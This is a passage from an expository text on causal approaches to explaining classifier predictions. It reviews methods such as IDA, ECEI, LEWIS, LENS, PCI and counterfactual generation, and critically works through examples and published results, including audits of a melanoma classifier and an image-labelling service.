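The right adjustment depends on the graph, and causal discovery usually produces several possible graphs. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, proposed calculating the effect in each graph and reporting all the results. Causal SHAP uses this method, called IDA, to estimate the strength of arrows. They wanted to find out which of a bacterium's genes affect its production of vitamin B₂, so that biologists could test the most promising ones first.

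IDA runs the PC algorithm and considers every graph that fits the result. In each graph, it regresses the outcome on the feature and the feature's direct causes. The feature's coefficient is its total effect if that graph is correct. Listing all the graphs is slow when there are many variables. Maathuis and colleagues prove that it is enough to list each feature's possible sets of direct causes, which is much faster.

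Suppose a network gives the label "sparrow" to 90% of birds with striped wings and 10% of the others, regardless of beak shape. Striped wings occur in 80% of birds with short beaks and 30% of the rest. If there are no hidden common causes, either beak shape influences wing pattern or wing pattern influences beak shape. The total effect of a short beak on the probability of that label is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the first case and 0 in the second. The effect of striped wings is 0.8 in both.

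Maathuis and colleagues rank features by the smallest absolute value in the set, which is a lower bound on the size of the effect. Here the bounds are 0.8 for stripes and 0 for the beak, which is the right order. However, IDA assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so it doesn't consider the correct graph, in which the species influences both features. In its original form, IDA also assumes that the variables are normally distributed. *Estimating causal effects of time-dependent exposures on a binary endpoint* (2018) mentions an extension to data in which every variable is binary.

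*Estimating Causal Effects with Ancestral Graph Markov Models* (Malinsky and Spirtes, 2016) extends IDA to FCI's output. Its algorithm, LV-IDA, goes through the graphs that a PAG represents. For each graph, it records an effect of 0 if the feature isn't a cause of the outcome, and "NA" if a hidden common cause might make every available adjustment wrong. Otherwise it estimates the effect with a regression, which requires linear relationships.

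With the horizontal bar missing, hidden confounders limit what these rules can estimate about the shapes. The triangle correctly gets 0 in every graph. The vertical bar gets 0 in the graphs where it isn't a cause and "NA" in all the others, so the data don't determine its effect, even though it has the largest total effect of the four shapes.

Bounds are still possible in this case. Bellot (2023), in *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence*, derives them from a PAG. The starting point is an older result that requires no graph at all:

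P(Z = z, Ŷ = 1) ≤ P(Ŷ = 1 | do(Z = z)) ≤ P(Z = z, Ŷ = 1) + 1 − P(Z = z)

The lower bound assumes that every image without the value z would get a prediction of 0 if someone gave it that value, and the upper bound assumes that every such image would get a 1. For the vertical bar, this puts the probability of a 1 between 0.36 and 0.91 if every image has the bar, and between 0 and 0.45 if none does. The effect is therefore between

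0.36 − 0.45 = −0.09 and 0.91 − 0 = 0.91

For a feature with two values, this interval always has a width of 1 and includes 0, so it can never show that the feature has an effect. Bellot proves that using the PAG gives bounds at least as tight, and often tighter. The PAG doesn't tighten the bounds for the vertical bar, because neither of the other recorded shapes is a possible cause of the prediction. An analyst who assumed no hidden common cause would report the observed difference of 0.80, which isn't far from the correct 0.72, but nothing in the data would justify the assumption.

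### Combinations that never occur

Adjustment compares cases that differ in one feature but have the same values for the variables adjusted for. This requires positivity, which means that every value of the feature occurs at every combination of values of those variables.

The horizontal bar meets this requirement, but 549 images have to represent all 5,482 without a vertical bar. With only five such images, each would have a weight of about 1,100, and an error that changed one of their predictions from 0 to 1 would raise the estimated effect by 0.11. With no such images, weighting would ignore the images without a vertical bar, and the effect would appear to be 1 instead of 0.45. A regression would still produce a number for the missing combination, but that number would come from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from data.

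Positivity concerns the features, so a classifier's output can't violate it directly, even if the input fully determines the output. But in tasks that a classifier can do nearly perfectly, the features often almost determine the label as well. This causes problems because the label is often what one has to adjust for. In the earlier example of the coloured bars, orientation determines the label, so someone who adjusts for the label to estimate the effect of orientation will find no vertical bars labelled 0 to compare with the horizontal ones. An accurate network also gives nearly the same prediction to every image with a given label, so adjusting for the label leaves hardly any variation in the output to explain.

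With 26 bird features, most combinations of values never occur, even with merged categories. One option is to estimate the effect only for the kinds of bird that occur with both values of the feature, but the result is not the effect for the whole population.

### Effects from recorded inputs and outputs

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, estimate the effect of each input on a model's output from a table of inputs and outputs. They treat one input at a time as if it were a medical treatment and adjust for all the others by weighting. They calculate the weights in six ways and count an input as a cause if its effect is significant at the 0.05 level.

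Khademi and Honavar's first test uses 12 simulated inputs. The first three are all close to 1 in the half of cases labeled 1, and all close to −1 in the half labeled 0. The other nine are noise. They ran a trained network on 1,000 cases and report that all six methods identified exactly the first three inputs as causes. Their results don't quite match this, because four of the six methods gave the twelfth input a p-value of 0.04. A false positive is not very surprising here, since testing nine irrelevant inputs at the 0.05 level produces at least one about 37% of the time if the tests are independent.

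Positivity is a bigger problem because the first three inputs always switch together, so the data contain no case in which the first is near −1 while the other two are near 1. A network that used only the first input could label all 1,000 cases the same way as one that used all three. The estimates for the first input range from 0.62 to 2.53 depending on the method. The first three inputs are significant under all six methods, but this mostly reflects how the data were made and is little evidence of which of the three the network uses.

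In a second test, a network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, gender and 16 measurements of the voice. Older patients got higher predictions under all six methods, with estimates between 15.2 and 16.8. But the estimates for RAP, a measure of vocal jitter, range from about −4,800 to 23,800, although the severity scale ends below 200. Under five of the six methods, the estimates for another measure, DDP, are similar in size to those for RAP and opposite in sign. This is probably because DDP is by definition three times RAP, so neither has a separate effect to estimate.

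Khademi and Honavar recommend trusting effects on which the methods agree. This rule would rightly exclude RAP and DDP, but agreement isn't sufficient, because all six methods use the same data and can share the same gap, as in the first simulation.

Khademi and Honavar assume that they can run the model on any input, so it is also unclear why they estimate these effects from records. In both of these tests the features are the model's own inputs, so a partial dependence plot would give the direct effects without weights or an assumption about hidden confounders. It would also cover feature combinations that the records lack, although the network's behaviour on those may be arbitrary. Khademi and Honavar use records because an earlier causal method required access to a network's internal structure, but a partial dependence plot doesn't require that either.

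Records are more useful when someone has only a log of past predictions. They are also useful when the features aren't inputs, as in Khademi and Honavar's remaining test, on handwritten digits. They compressed each image into ten numbers and estimated the effect of each number on the digit the network predicted. To check the results, they set the important numbers to zero and found that the rebuilt images looked distorted. This shows that the numbers matter to the image, but they would have to run the network on the rebuilt images and see whether its answer changed to show that the numbers matter to the prediction.

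## Explaining one prediction

In the shapes example, the average direct effect of a vertical bar is 0.42, but the effect on any one image is either 1 or 0. Someone who asks why the classifier gave an image its label wants to know which it is for that image.

### Switching one feature and holding the rest

Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, define an effect for this purpose. They assume that the prediction and every feature are yes-or-no variables. For a feature Zᵢ, they imagine an experiment that sets all the other features, Z′, to the values z′ they have in this case and then switches Zᵢ on and off. The explanatory causal effect (ECE) is

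ECE(Zᵢ | z′) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(Zᵢ = 1), do(Z′ = z′)) − P(Ŷ = 1 | do(Zᵢ = 0), do(Z′ = z′))

This is a controlled direct effect, with everything else held at the values it has in that case. For an image with a triangle and both bars, the effect is 1 for each bar and 0 for the triangle.

A feature with an arrow straight into the prediction is one of the prediction's parents. Let p′ stand for the values of the other parents in this case. Li and colleagues prove that if Zᵢ is a parent, then

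ECE(Zᵢ | z′) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Zᵢ = 1, p′) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Zᵢ = 0, p′)

and that the effect is 0 if Zᵢ isn't a parent. Once all the parents are fixed, no other feature can affect the prediction, so the rest of z′ drops out. And if there are no hidden common causes, cases that merely happen to have certain parent values get the same predictions, on average, as cases that somebody set to those values. That removes the do.

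This result is attractive because it requires knowing little of the causal graph. In the earlier sparrow example, the total effect of a short beak couldn't be determined from the data because it depended on the direction of an arrow between two features. The direct effect is 0 whichever way the arrow points. The prediction's parents are also comparatively easy to find, because the prediction causes nothing. If there are no hidden common causes, any feature that stays linked to the prediction after the independence tests must be a parent.

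### The ECEI algorithm

Li and colleagues turn the theorem into a program called ECEI (Explanatory Causal Effect based Interpretation), which starts from a table of features and predictions.

1. It runs PC-Select, a relative of the PC algorithm that looks only for features directly linked to the prediction, and treats these as the parents.
2. It estimates each parent's average effect, weighting the combinations of the other parents by how often they occur.
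3. It searches for combinations of feature values that occur often enough to matter, such as "American, female and not self-employed". Each becomes a new yes-or-no feature.
4. It keeps a combination that contains a parent only if its average effect is larger than that of its strongest parent. Combinations of features that aren't parents can also stay, as "combined causes".
5. It recalculates all the effects, never holding a combination fixed while switching one of its parts, and drops redundant combinations.
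6. It ranks what remains, by average effect to explain the model and by the effect at one case's values to explain one prediction.

The combinations can recover causes that PC-Select misses. Suppose a classifier predicts 1 when exactly one of two features is present, and each feature is an independent coin flip. Neither feature alone is correlated with the prediction, so PC-Select drops both. But cases with the first feature and not the second always get a 1, compared with a third of the other cases, so this combination is correlated with the prediction.

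According to the theorem, though, if PC-Select has found all the parents, the remaining features can't affect the prediction, either separately or together. A high score for a combination of these features is therefore a sign that faithfulness has failed, as it does in the coin-flip example, or that PC-Select has missed a parent.

### Agreement with LIME and SHAP

Li and colleagues tested ECEI on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The task in the Adult data, from the 1994 US census, is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person with a low predicted income, ECEI's top features were being unmarried (0.307), having no college degree (0.097), not having a professional job (0.061), not working more than 50 hours a week (0.042) and not being under 30 (0.028). LIME also ranked being unmarried first (0.28), followed by having no college degree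 (0.19).

The task in the German Credit data is to tell good credit risks from bad ones. For one applicant predicted to be a good risk, ECEI gave a score of 0.389 to not having an overdrawn account and 0.262 to owning a home, while LIME gave the same features 0.23 and 0.09. ECEI's third feature, with a score of 0.152, combined being a skilled foreign worker with having no other debtors or guarantors.

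The lists overlap a good deal. LIME and SHAP both listed four of ECEI's five features for the person in the Adult data. For the credit applicant, ECEI's top five included three single features. LIME listed all three and SHAP listed two. For a mushroom, LIME and SHAP listed the same three of ECEI's four single features. In a photograph of a face, ECEI's top four superpixels matched LIME's. For a message that a forest assigned to a Christian newsgroup rather than an atheist one, ECEI and LIME both ranked the word "rutgers" first, with values of 0.033 and 0.04. Rutgers is a university, so the forest may have learned where messages came from rather than what they were about. ECEI's next three entries were pairs of words such as "jesus" and "god".

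Li and colleagues take this agreement as a good sign, and where the methods differ, they argue that ECEI's answer is reasonable. The agreement is unlikely to be luck, because the Adult data have 14 features and two random lists of five would share four or more only about 2% of the time. But nobody knows the true effects here, and methods that all respond to association would also agree with each other. Agreement with LIME is therefore not the kind of severe test that Watson (2021) calls for in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, one that a wrong explanation would probably fail.

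The superpixels are even weaker evidence, because the two methods were probably summarising much the same experiment. The superpixels exist only in one photograph, so the table for ECEI presumably consisted of altered versions of that photograph, like the ones LIME uses.

The scores for the Adult data also don't exactly match the definition. The forest's inputs and its predicted class are all yes-or-no, so switching one input while holding the others fixed can only have an effect of −1, 0 or 1. ECEI reports 0.307 because few people in the data match this person on every parent, so the program holds fixed only the parents most strongly associated with the feature in question. The score is therefore an average over people who resemble this person in some respects.

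This may explain two oddities in the list. Li and colleagues read youth as a sign of low income, yet not being under 30 counts slightly towards a low income here. Also, this person worked fewer than 30 hours a week according to LIME's list, so switching on "more than 50 hours" while holding everything else fixed would mean they worked both fewer than 30 hours and more than 50.

### A hidden feature in a single image

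Suppose again that nobody recorded the horizontal bar in the shapes example, so the assumption of no hidden common causes fails. Circles are independent of the predictions, so PC-Select drops them and keeps the vertical bar and the triangle. FCI could rule out the triangle as a cause, but ECEI can't, because under its assumptions every feature linked to the prediction is a parent.

Take an image with a vertical bar. The classifier predicts 1 if the image also has a horizontal bar, as 80% of such images do. Triangles occur in 61.7% of images with a horizontal bar and 17.2% of images without one. Among images with a vertical bar, the share that get a prediction of 1 is therefore

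with a triangle: (0.80 × 0.617) / (0.80 × 0.617 + 0.20 × 0.172) = 0.93

without a triangle: (0.80 × 0.383) / (0.80 × 0.383 + 0.20 × 0.828) = 0.65

The triangle gets an apparent effect of 0.29 (from unrounded figures), but erasing it would change nothing.

The vertical bar's score is wrong too. For an image that also has a triangle, ECEI would give the bar 0.93. The true effect is 1 if the image has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't, but ECEI can't distinguish between the two cases.

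Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't consider hidden variables. This matters little on the Adult data, because the table contains all of the forest's inputs. But ECEI, like Khademi and Honavar's method, is mainly useful to people who can't run the model or whose features aren't the model's inputs. Hidden common causes are hard to rule out for features like a striped wing.

### Necessary or sufficient

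People who ask for the reason behind a prediction often have one of two questions in mind. If a review got a high predicted rating, would it have got one without the praise for the food? If a review got a low one, would adding such praise have been enough? Judea Pearl defined a probability for each question. In the notation of potential outcomes,

probability of necessity: PN = P(Ŷ(0) = 0 | Z = 1, Ŷ = 1)

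probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | Z = 0, Ŷ = 0)

Among cases that have both the feature and a positive prediction, PN is the share that would lose the positive prediction if they lost the feature. Among cases that have neither, PS is the share that would gain the positive prediction if they gained the feature.

The two can rank features differently. Suppose a classifier predicts a high rating if a review praises both the food and the service, or if the diner promises to come back. Suppose also that 80% of reviews praise the food, 80% praise the service and 10% contain the promise, and that these three features are independent.

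| Feature | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the food | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Promise to come back | 0.36 | 1.00 |

A review that contains the promise always gets a high prediction. But 64% of these reviews also praise the food and the service, so they would get a high prediction without the promise. Only the other 36% would not. Praise for the food changes a low prediction to a high one only if the review also praises the service, as 80% do. Yet most reviews that praise the food and get a high prediction would get a low one without that praise. Praise for the food is therefore usually the better explanation of a high prediction, although adding the promise is a more reliable way to produce one.

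The gap can be far larger when the outcome is rare. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) describes a cause whose probability of sufficiency is only about 1/100, but which scores 5/6 on the paper's measure of how well it explains the outcome. The paper proves that when the outcome is rare, a reasonably high score means the cause was very probably necessary.

### LEWIS

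*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a system that calculates these probabilities for everyone, for a group, or for people who share all of one person's recorded attributes. In one example, an applicant named Maeve was refused a loan. Changing the loan's purpose to furniture would have got it approved with a probability of 28%, which is the sufficiency of that change. Another applicant, Irrfan, was approved, but a worse credit history would have reversed the decision with a probability of 53%.

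If a feature has more than two values, LEWIS orders them. As *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) explains, necessity then concerns a decrease in the value and sufficiency an increase. Unlike ECEI, LEWIS lets the other features respond to the change, so its scores reflect total effects.

These probabilities are harder to estimate than average effects, because they depend on both potential outcomes of the same case. LEWIS needs a causal diagram that shows what to adjust for. It also assumes monotonicity, which means that raising a feature's value never turns a positive prediction into a negative one. If nothing confounds the relation, then

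PN = [P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0)] / P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1)

In the earlier example, mentioning low prices helps noodle bars and hurts grand restaurants. If the mention decides the prediction in both cases, half the reviews that mention low prices get a high prediction, and so do half of those that don't. The formula therefore gives 0. But every review that mentions low prices and has a high prediction is of a noodle bar, and would lose that prediction without the mention, so the true value is 1. Galhotra and colleagues also derive bounds that don't require monotonicity, but here those bounds are 0 and 1, so they don't narrow the range of possible values.

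This is an extreme case. In simulated credit data, LEWIS's scores stayed within 5% of the truth under milder violations, where fewer than a quarter of the people with a positive prediction would have lost it if the feature's value had been higher. The same data provide the best evidence for the method, because the true scores are known and LEWIS's estimates came close to them. LEWIS can also search for the easiest set of changes that would probably reverse a refusal. It found the easiest set for all 1,000 simulated applicants, and each set had a sufficiency above 0.9.

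In the simulation, age and sex affected the predicted credit score only through account status and savings. Galhotra and colleagues criticize SHAP for giving age and sex scores close to 0, but those scores are correct if the question is which inputs the program uses.

For real data, Galhotra and colleagues judge the results by how well they fit intuition and earlier research. In the German Credit data, credit history and account status had almost perfect sufficiency but low necessity. Their explanation is that several attributes support good credit, so losing one seldom overturns the decision. Age in the Adult data had high necessity and low sufficiency. Near-perfect scores deserve some caution because LEWIS reports the highest score over all pairs of a feature's values. A feature with many values has more chances to score high by luck, and the German data cover only 1,000 people.

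If the user supplies no causal diagram, LEWIS assumes there is no confounding and has the same problem as ECEI. If the horizontal bar were unrecorded, LEWIS would calculate the triangle's necessity among images with a vertical bar as 0.29 / 0.93 = 0.31, although no prediction depends on the triangle.

### Smallest sufficient sets

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, use the same two words for different quantities. For a condition c, such as "the review contains a promise to come back", and a prediction y,

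sufficiency = P(f(x) = y | c holds)

necessity = P(c holds | f(x) = y)

These are the precision and recall of the rule "if c, then y". In the restaurant example, the promise has a necessity of 0.15 by this definition, because only 15% of the reviews with a high prediction contain it. Its necessity by Pearl's definition was 0.36, so a score's name isn't enough to know what it measures. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) uses another variant for parts of a time series, where sufficiency considers only cases in which removing the part changes the prediction.

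Watson and colleagues' program, LENS, lists the smallest sets of conditions whose probability of sufficiency exceeds a chosen threshold. It estimates this probability by mixing values from the input with values from reference cases. One of their classifiers wrongly classified the film review "read book forget movie" as favourable. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together enough for this prediction, and that replacing any one of them reversed it. Watson and colleagues used "plate" as the replacement because the usual placeholder for an unknown word was enough to produce a favourable prediction. As with SHAP, the explanation depends on what replaces the missing parts.

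Watson and colleagues compared LENS with SHAP on 50 credit applicants and 25 emails. For every set size from one to nine features, LENS's sets had higher sufficiency than SHAP's top features. They also compared LENS with Anchors, which looks for sufficient conditions too. Anchors missed the 0.9 sufficiency threshold for 14 of 100 applicants and LENS for none, though Anchors' default setting allows a failure rate of 10%. These results mainly confirm that LENS's search works, because it searches for sufficiency, which is what the tests measure.

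LENS examines every subset of the features, so it can't handle raw pixels. Watson and colleagues argue that explanations with many parts don't help people anyway, and suggest first grouping the input into a few meaningful features. For emails, they used features such as the sender, the subject and the first sentence.

### Features that never had a chance to matter

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the scores above fail. A bank checks the credit of male loan applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. If she had been a man, the bank would still have rejected her for her bad credit, and if she had had good credit, it wouldn't have looked at it. Neither her gender nor her credit was therefore necessary for the rejection, even though the reason for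 it was plainly her gender.

Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation gets this right by holding some intermediate facts, called witnesses, fixed. Here the witness is that Alice did not fail a credit check. With that held fixed, she would get the loan if she were a man, but not if only her credit improved. Applying Halpern's definition means checking whether any choice of witnesses reveals a dependence, and this search quickly becomes too long. In the tests by Urbaniak and colleagues, an exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables.

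Their alternative, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), averages over choices of witnesses instead. These choices range between holding every other feature fixed, as ECEI does, and letting everything downstream respond, as LEWIS does. To illustrate PCI, they make the bank's decisions less predictable. The bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects anyone it doesn't check. Men who fail the check still get a loan 5% of the time, and women who pass get one 90% of the time. The table gives the probability that Alice would have got the loan after each change.

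| What changes | Nothing held fixed | Result of the check held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.045 | 0.71 |
| Credit | 0.18 | 0 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.71 |

With nothing held fixed, credit looks more important than gender, and Pearl's probability of necessity ranks them the same way, with 0.18 for credit and 0.045 for gender. PCI gives all six cells equal weight and adds up those in which the feature changes:

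gender: (0.045 + 0.71 + 0.90 + 0.71) / 6 = 0.39

credit: (0.18 + 0 + 0.90 + 0.71) / 6 = 0.30

Gender now comes first. Urbaniak and colleagues report 0.263 and 0.199 because they multiply each score by an extra ⅔, the chance that the feature is among those that change. Their own definition includes this factor only once. The extra factor doesn't change the order.

The order depends on the analyst treating the result of the check as a witness; otherwise credit comes first. PCI also needs a complete probabilistic model of how the variables influence one another, which someone with only a classifier and a table of features doesn't have. Urbaniak and colleagues ran PCI on a house-price model in commercial use, where it spread responsibility over many more variables than SHAP did. They don't claim this confirms the scores, because nobody knows the right answer for that model.

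## Changing a feature and observing the prediction

The estimates in the last two sections came mostly from records of features and predictions. Someone who can run the classifier can instead change one feature of an input, keep the rest, and see how the prediction changes for this counterfactual input. This avoids the problem of hidden common causes, because whoever makes the edit decides the feature's value. Sani and colleagues work from recorded data, but they note that simulating interventions directly may be even more informative. Edits can go wrong, though, and most work in this area is about making good edits and detecting bad ones.

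### Two audits

Doctors mark suspicious moles with violet ink, so ink and melanoma may well appear together in a classifier's training images. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. Researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without markings from a surgical pen. They also cropped the photographs to remove the ink. The last column of the table below gives the number of false alarms, calculated from the percentages.

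| Photograph | Melanomas detected | Benign moles classified correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |

Ink added 41 false alarms among 107 benign moles, so its average effect on the prediction "melanoma" was 0.38 for these moles. The researchers photographed every mole with and without ink, so they didn't have to adjust for how suspicious each mole looked.

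The last row shows that an edit can change more than the feature it targets. If cropping had only removed the ink, the cropped photographs would have produced about 17 false alarms, as the never-marked photographs did. They produced 3, so cropping must have changed something else that affects the network's predictions, perhaps the amount of surrounding skin or the size of the mole in the frame. Someone with only the marked and cropped photographs would have overestimated the effect of ink, putting it at 0.51.

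The other audit used photo editing. In April 2020 the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch tested Google's image-labelling service on pictures of hand-held thermometers. Kayser-Bril reports in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* that the service returned "gun" for a picture of a dark-skinned person with a thermometer and "electronic device" for a similar picture of a light-skinned person. Because these were different pictures, something other than skin colour may have caused the difference in labels. AlgorithmWatch then edited a single picture, putting a salmon-coloured overlay on a dark-skinned hand, and the label changed from "gun" to "monocular".

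This experiment establishes an effect on one image. Google replied that it had found thermometers and other objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, and had found no evidence of systemic bias. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher who tested several more images, thought the labels might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. Both views are compatible with the experiment, because an edit can remove the label "gun" from some images and add it to as many others.

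The overlay may also have changed more than skin colour, since it can hide shading and texture. A dark brown overlay would have been a useful control. If it had also removed the label "gun", skin colour would have been an unlikely explanation. But Google had changed the service by 6 April, three days after the experiment, so outsiders can no longer run this control on the version that made the mistake.

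### The causal concept effect

The causal concept effect (CaCE) of Goyal and colleagues covers both audits. In their structural model, the features come from some process h, and a second process g turns them into an input:

(Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_k) = h(noise)

X = g(Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_k, further noise)

To intervene on Z₀, we let h produce all the features as usual, replace Z₀ with the value we want and then run g. The effect is therefore an average over pairs of inputs that share everything except Z₀:

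CaCE = E[ f(g(1, Z₁, …, Z_k, noise)) − f(g(0, Z₁, …, Z_k, noise)) ]

The other features don't respond to the change, so this is an average direct effect in the terms used earlier.

Usually f is a program we can run, and g is the difficult part. In the skin study, g was a pen and a camera. For photographs of streets, g could be the whole natural process that puts cars and bicycles on roads, or a program that pastes the same picture of a car onto every photograph. Pasting is far easier, but a network may respond differently to a pasted car than to a real one, and then the two processes give different effects.

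### Generating the missing image

Most features can't be changed with a pen, so Goyal and colleagues train a generative model to stand in for g. They use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder that turns z back into an image. Both networks also receive the feature's value and the class label, so z only has to describe everything else. There are two ways to estimate the effect from this model.

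One is to sample pairs. We draw z at random, run the decoder once with the feature present and once with it absent, and subtract the predictions:

f(decoder(z, 1, label)) − f(decoder(z, 0, label))

The average over many values of z is the estimate.

The other is to edit real images. We run the encoder on an image x that has the feature, and then run the decoder with the feature switched off:

f(x) − f(decoder(encoder(x), 0, label))

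This also gives an effect for a single image. In one example, a network that classifies faces as men or women assigned a probability of 0.88 to "woman" for a photograph of someone in glasses, and 0.40 without the glasses. In this network's training photographs, 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For a second network, trained on a 60/40 split, the prediction for another photograph changed only from 0.94 to 0.92.

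### Results against true effects

Goyal and colleagues tested the estimates on images they could change exactly. Besides the coloured bars described in earlier sections, they used a more realistic test, in which they pasted a picture of an object, always the same size and in the same place, onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two classes because networks easily confuse them. With classes that are easier to tell apart, the object had no effect on the networks' predictions.

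They compared the VAE with two simpler measures: the plain difference between average predictions with and without the feature, and TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. TCAV finds a direction in a network's internal activity that separates images with a feature from images without it. Its score for a class is the share of that class's images for which a small step in this direction raises the class's output.

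In the table, "60/40" means that 60% of the images in one class and 40% in the other have the feature. Nobody knows the true effect for blonde hair, so the first column of numbers comes from StarGAN, another image generator.

| Feature and split | True effect | Sampled pairs | Edited images | Plain difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar colour, 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
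| Bar colour, 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bar colour, 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Object in room, 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Object in room, 99/1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Object in room, 99/50 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Blonde hair, 60/40 | 0.05 (StarGAN) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair, 99/1 | 0.52 (StarGAN) | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

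The plain difference mostly reflects the dataset, as in the earlier 90/10 example. With a 60/40 split, any network that classifies every bar correctly would have a difference of 0.2, close to the measured 0.21.

TCAV has a similar weakness. Green bars are mostly vertical, so a direction that separates green from red also partly separates vertical from horizontal. In the 90/10 version of the bars, TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0 even though the network ignored colour completely. A TCAV score measures how often the output rises, not by how much, so comparing it directly with the size of an effect is a little unfair. But the scores also don't reliably show which effects are larger. With a 60/40 split, bar colour has no effect and scores 0.76, while the object in the room has an effect of 0.13 and scores 0.72.

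Sampling pairs works very well here, with an average error of 0.03 over the eight settings that Goyal and colleagues report for bars and rooms. Editing real images has an average error of 0.20, hardly better than the 0.25 of the plain difference, and for the rooms alone it is worse (0.20 against 0.15). Editing does well on a third dataset, handwritten digits in 13 colours. With the strongest link between digit and colour, the true effect is 0.094, editing gives 0.099 and sampling gives 0.097.

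The results may be poor because z still contains some information about the feature, so the decoder only partly recolours the bar and the effect looks too small. Another possible reason is that editing compares a real image with a generated one, while sampling compares two generated images. If the network responds to the blur of generated images, the blur affects only one of the two images when we edit but both when we sample.

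### Texts rewritten by language models

Changing a single feature is easier in text, because a language model can follow an instruction to change only that feature. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon et al., 2023) uses this method to explain classifiers of restaurant reviews. For example, a language model instructed to make the service good changes "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The difference between the classifier's predictions for the two versions is the estimated effect of service on its prediction for this review.

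The instruction must specify what to keep the same, which depends on the effect one wants to measure. In another example, a patient describes a bad cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. For the direct effect of the cough, Gat and colleagues tell GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the other two symptoms the same, and it does. For the total effect, they tell it to keep only the loss of taste the same, and they add that a cough could affect the throat. The throat clearly improves in one of two rewrites but hardly changes in the other.

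Either text could be right for a given patient, but an average over many rewrites is correct only if throats improve as often in the rewrites as they would in reality. Gat and colleagues suggest weighting the rewrites to correct for this. *LIBERTy* (2026) instead passes the changed feature through a known causal model, which determines what happens to the throat, and then produces the text. This requires a trusted causal model, which is easy to have only for artificial data.

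To test the method, Gat and colleagues compared their estimates with the effects of human-written edits to the same reviews. Their error score averages three measures of distance, and 0 means perfect agreement. ChatGPT scored 0.32 with instructions alone and 0.30 with three examples. T5, a much smaller model, scored 0.28 after training on human-edited reviews. Choosing another review at random with the right kind of service scored 0.66.

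Averaging over ten rewrites of each review instead of one lowered ChatGPT's error with examples only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.28. If the errors of different rewrites were unrelated, averaging ten would reduce the error to about a third, so most of the remaining disagreement with the human edits must be common to all ten. Some of it probably comes from the human edits themselves, since each is only one of many ways to change the review. The rest would be systematic error in ChatGPT's rewrites.

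This matters for a theorem in the same paper. Gat and colleagues call a method order-faithful if it ranks one feature's effect above another's exactly when the true effect is larger. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always have this property, while for any method that uses only observed inputs, predictions and feature values, there are cases where a hidden confounder reverses the ranking. But their definition of an approximate counterfactual requires that its errors average out to zero:

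f(approximate version) = f(true version) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

Given this assumption, the first half of the theorem follows almost immediately. It doesn't apply to a language model that also corrects the spelling of every review it edits.

### Matching

Rewriting takes time, and some texts are too private to send to another company's model. Gat and colleagues propose searching a collection of existing reviews instead for one that could pass as the edited version. For the review of the lobster and the rude waiter, a good match would be "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service". It has the same values as the edited review for food, service and ambiance, although it describes a different meal.

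The search needs a measure of similarity that gives weight to the right things. Gat and colleagues train a network that turns each review into a list of numbers, so that similar reviews get similar lists. For every training review they collect four kinds of text:

- successful edits by ChatGPT, with only the service changed
- real reviews with good service and the same values for the other features
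- wrong edits, such as "Excellent lobster and rude waiter", which drops the decor and leaves the service bad
- real reviews whose other features differ

Training pushes the similarities into this order, with successful edits closest to the original. It does so by comparing two kinds at a time. If s₊ is the similarity to a text that should be closer and s₋ the similarity to one that should be further away, the loss for that comparison is

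−log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)) ]

where τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences. The loss is small when s₊ is well above s₋. Four kinds of text make six comparisons, and the total loss is their sum.

This method had an error of 0.52 with one match and 0.46 with ten. It did better than the other matching methods tested, whose errors with one match ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, but much worse than rewriting, mainly because it lacked good candidates. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the collection, the error fell to 0.09. When they instead tested tweets on one subject and allowed only matches from other subjects, the error was 0.59, compared with 0.66 for random matches.

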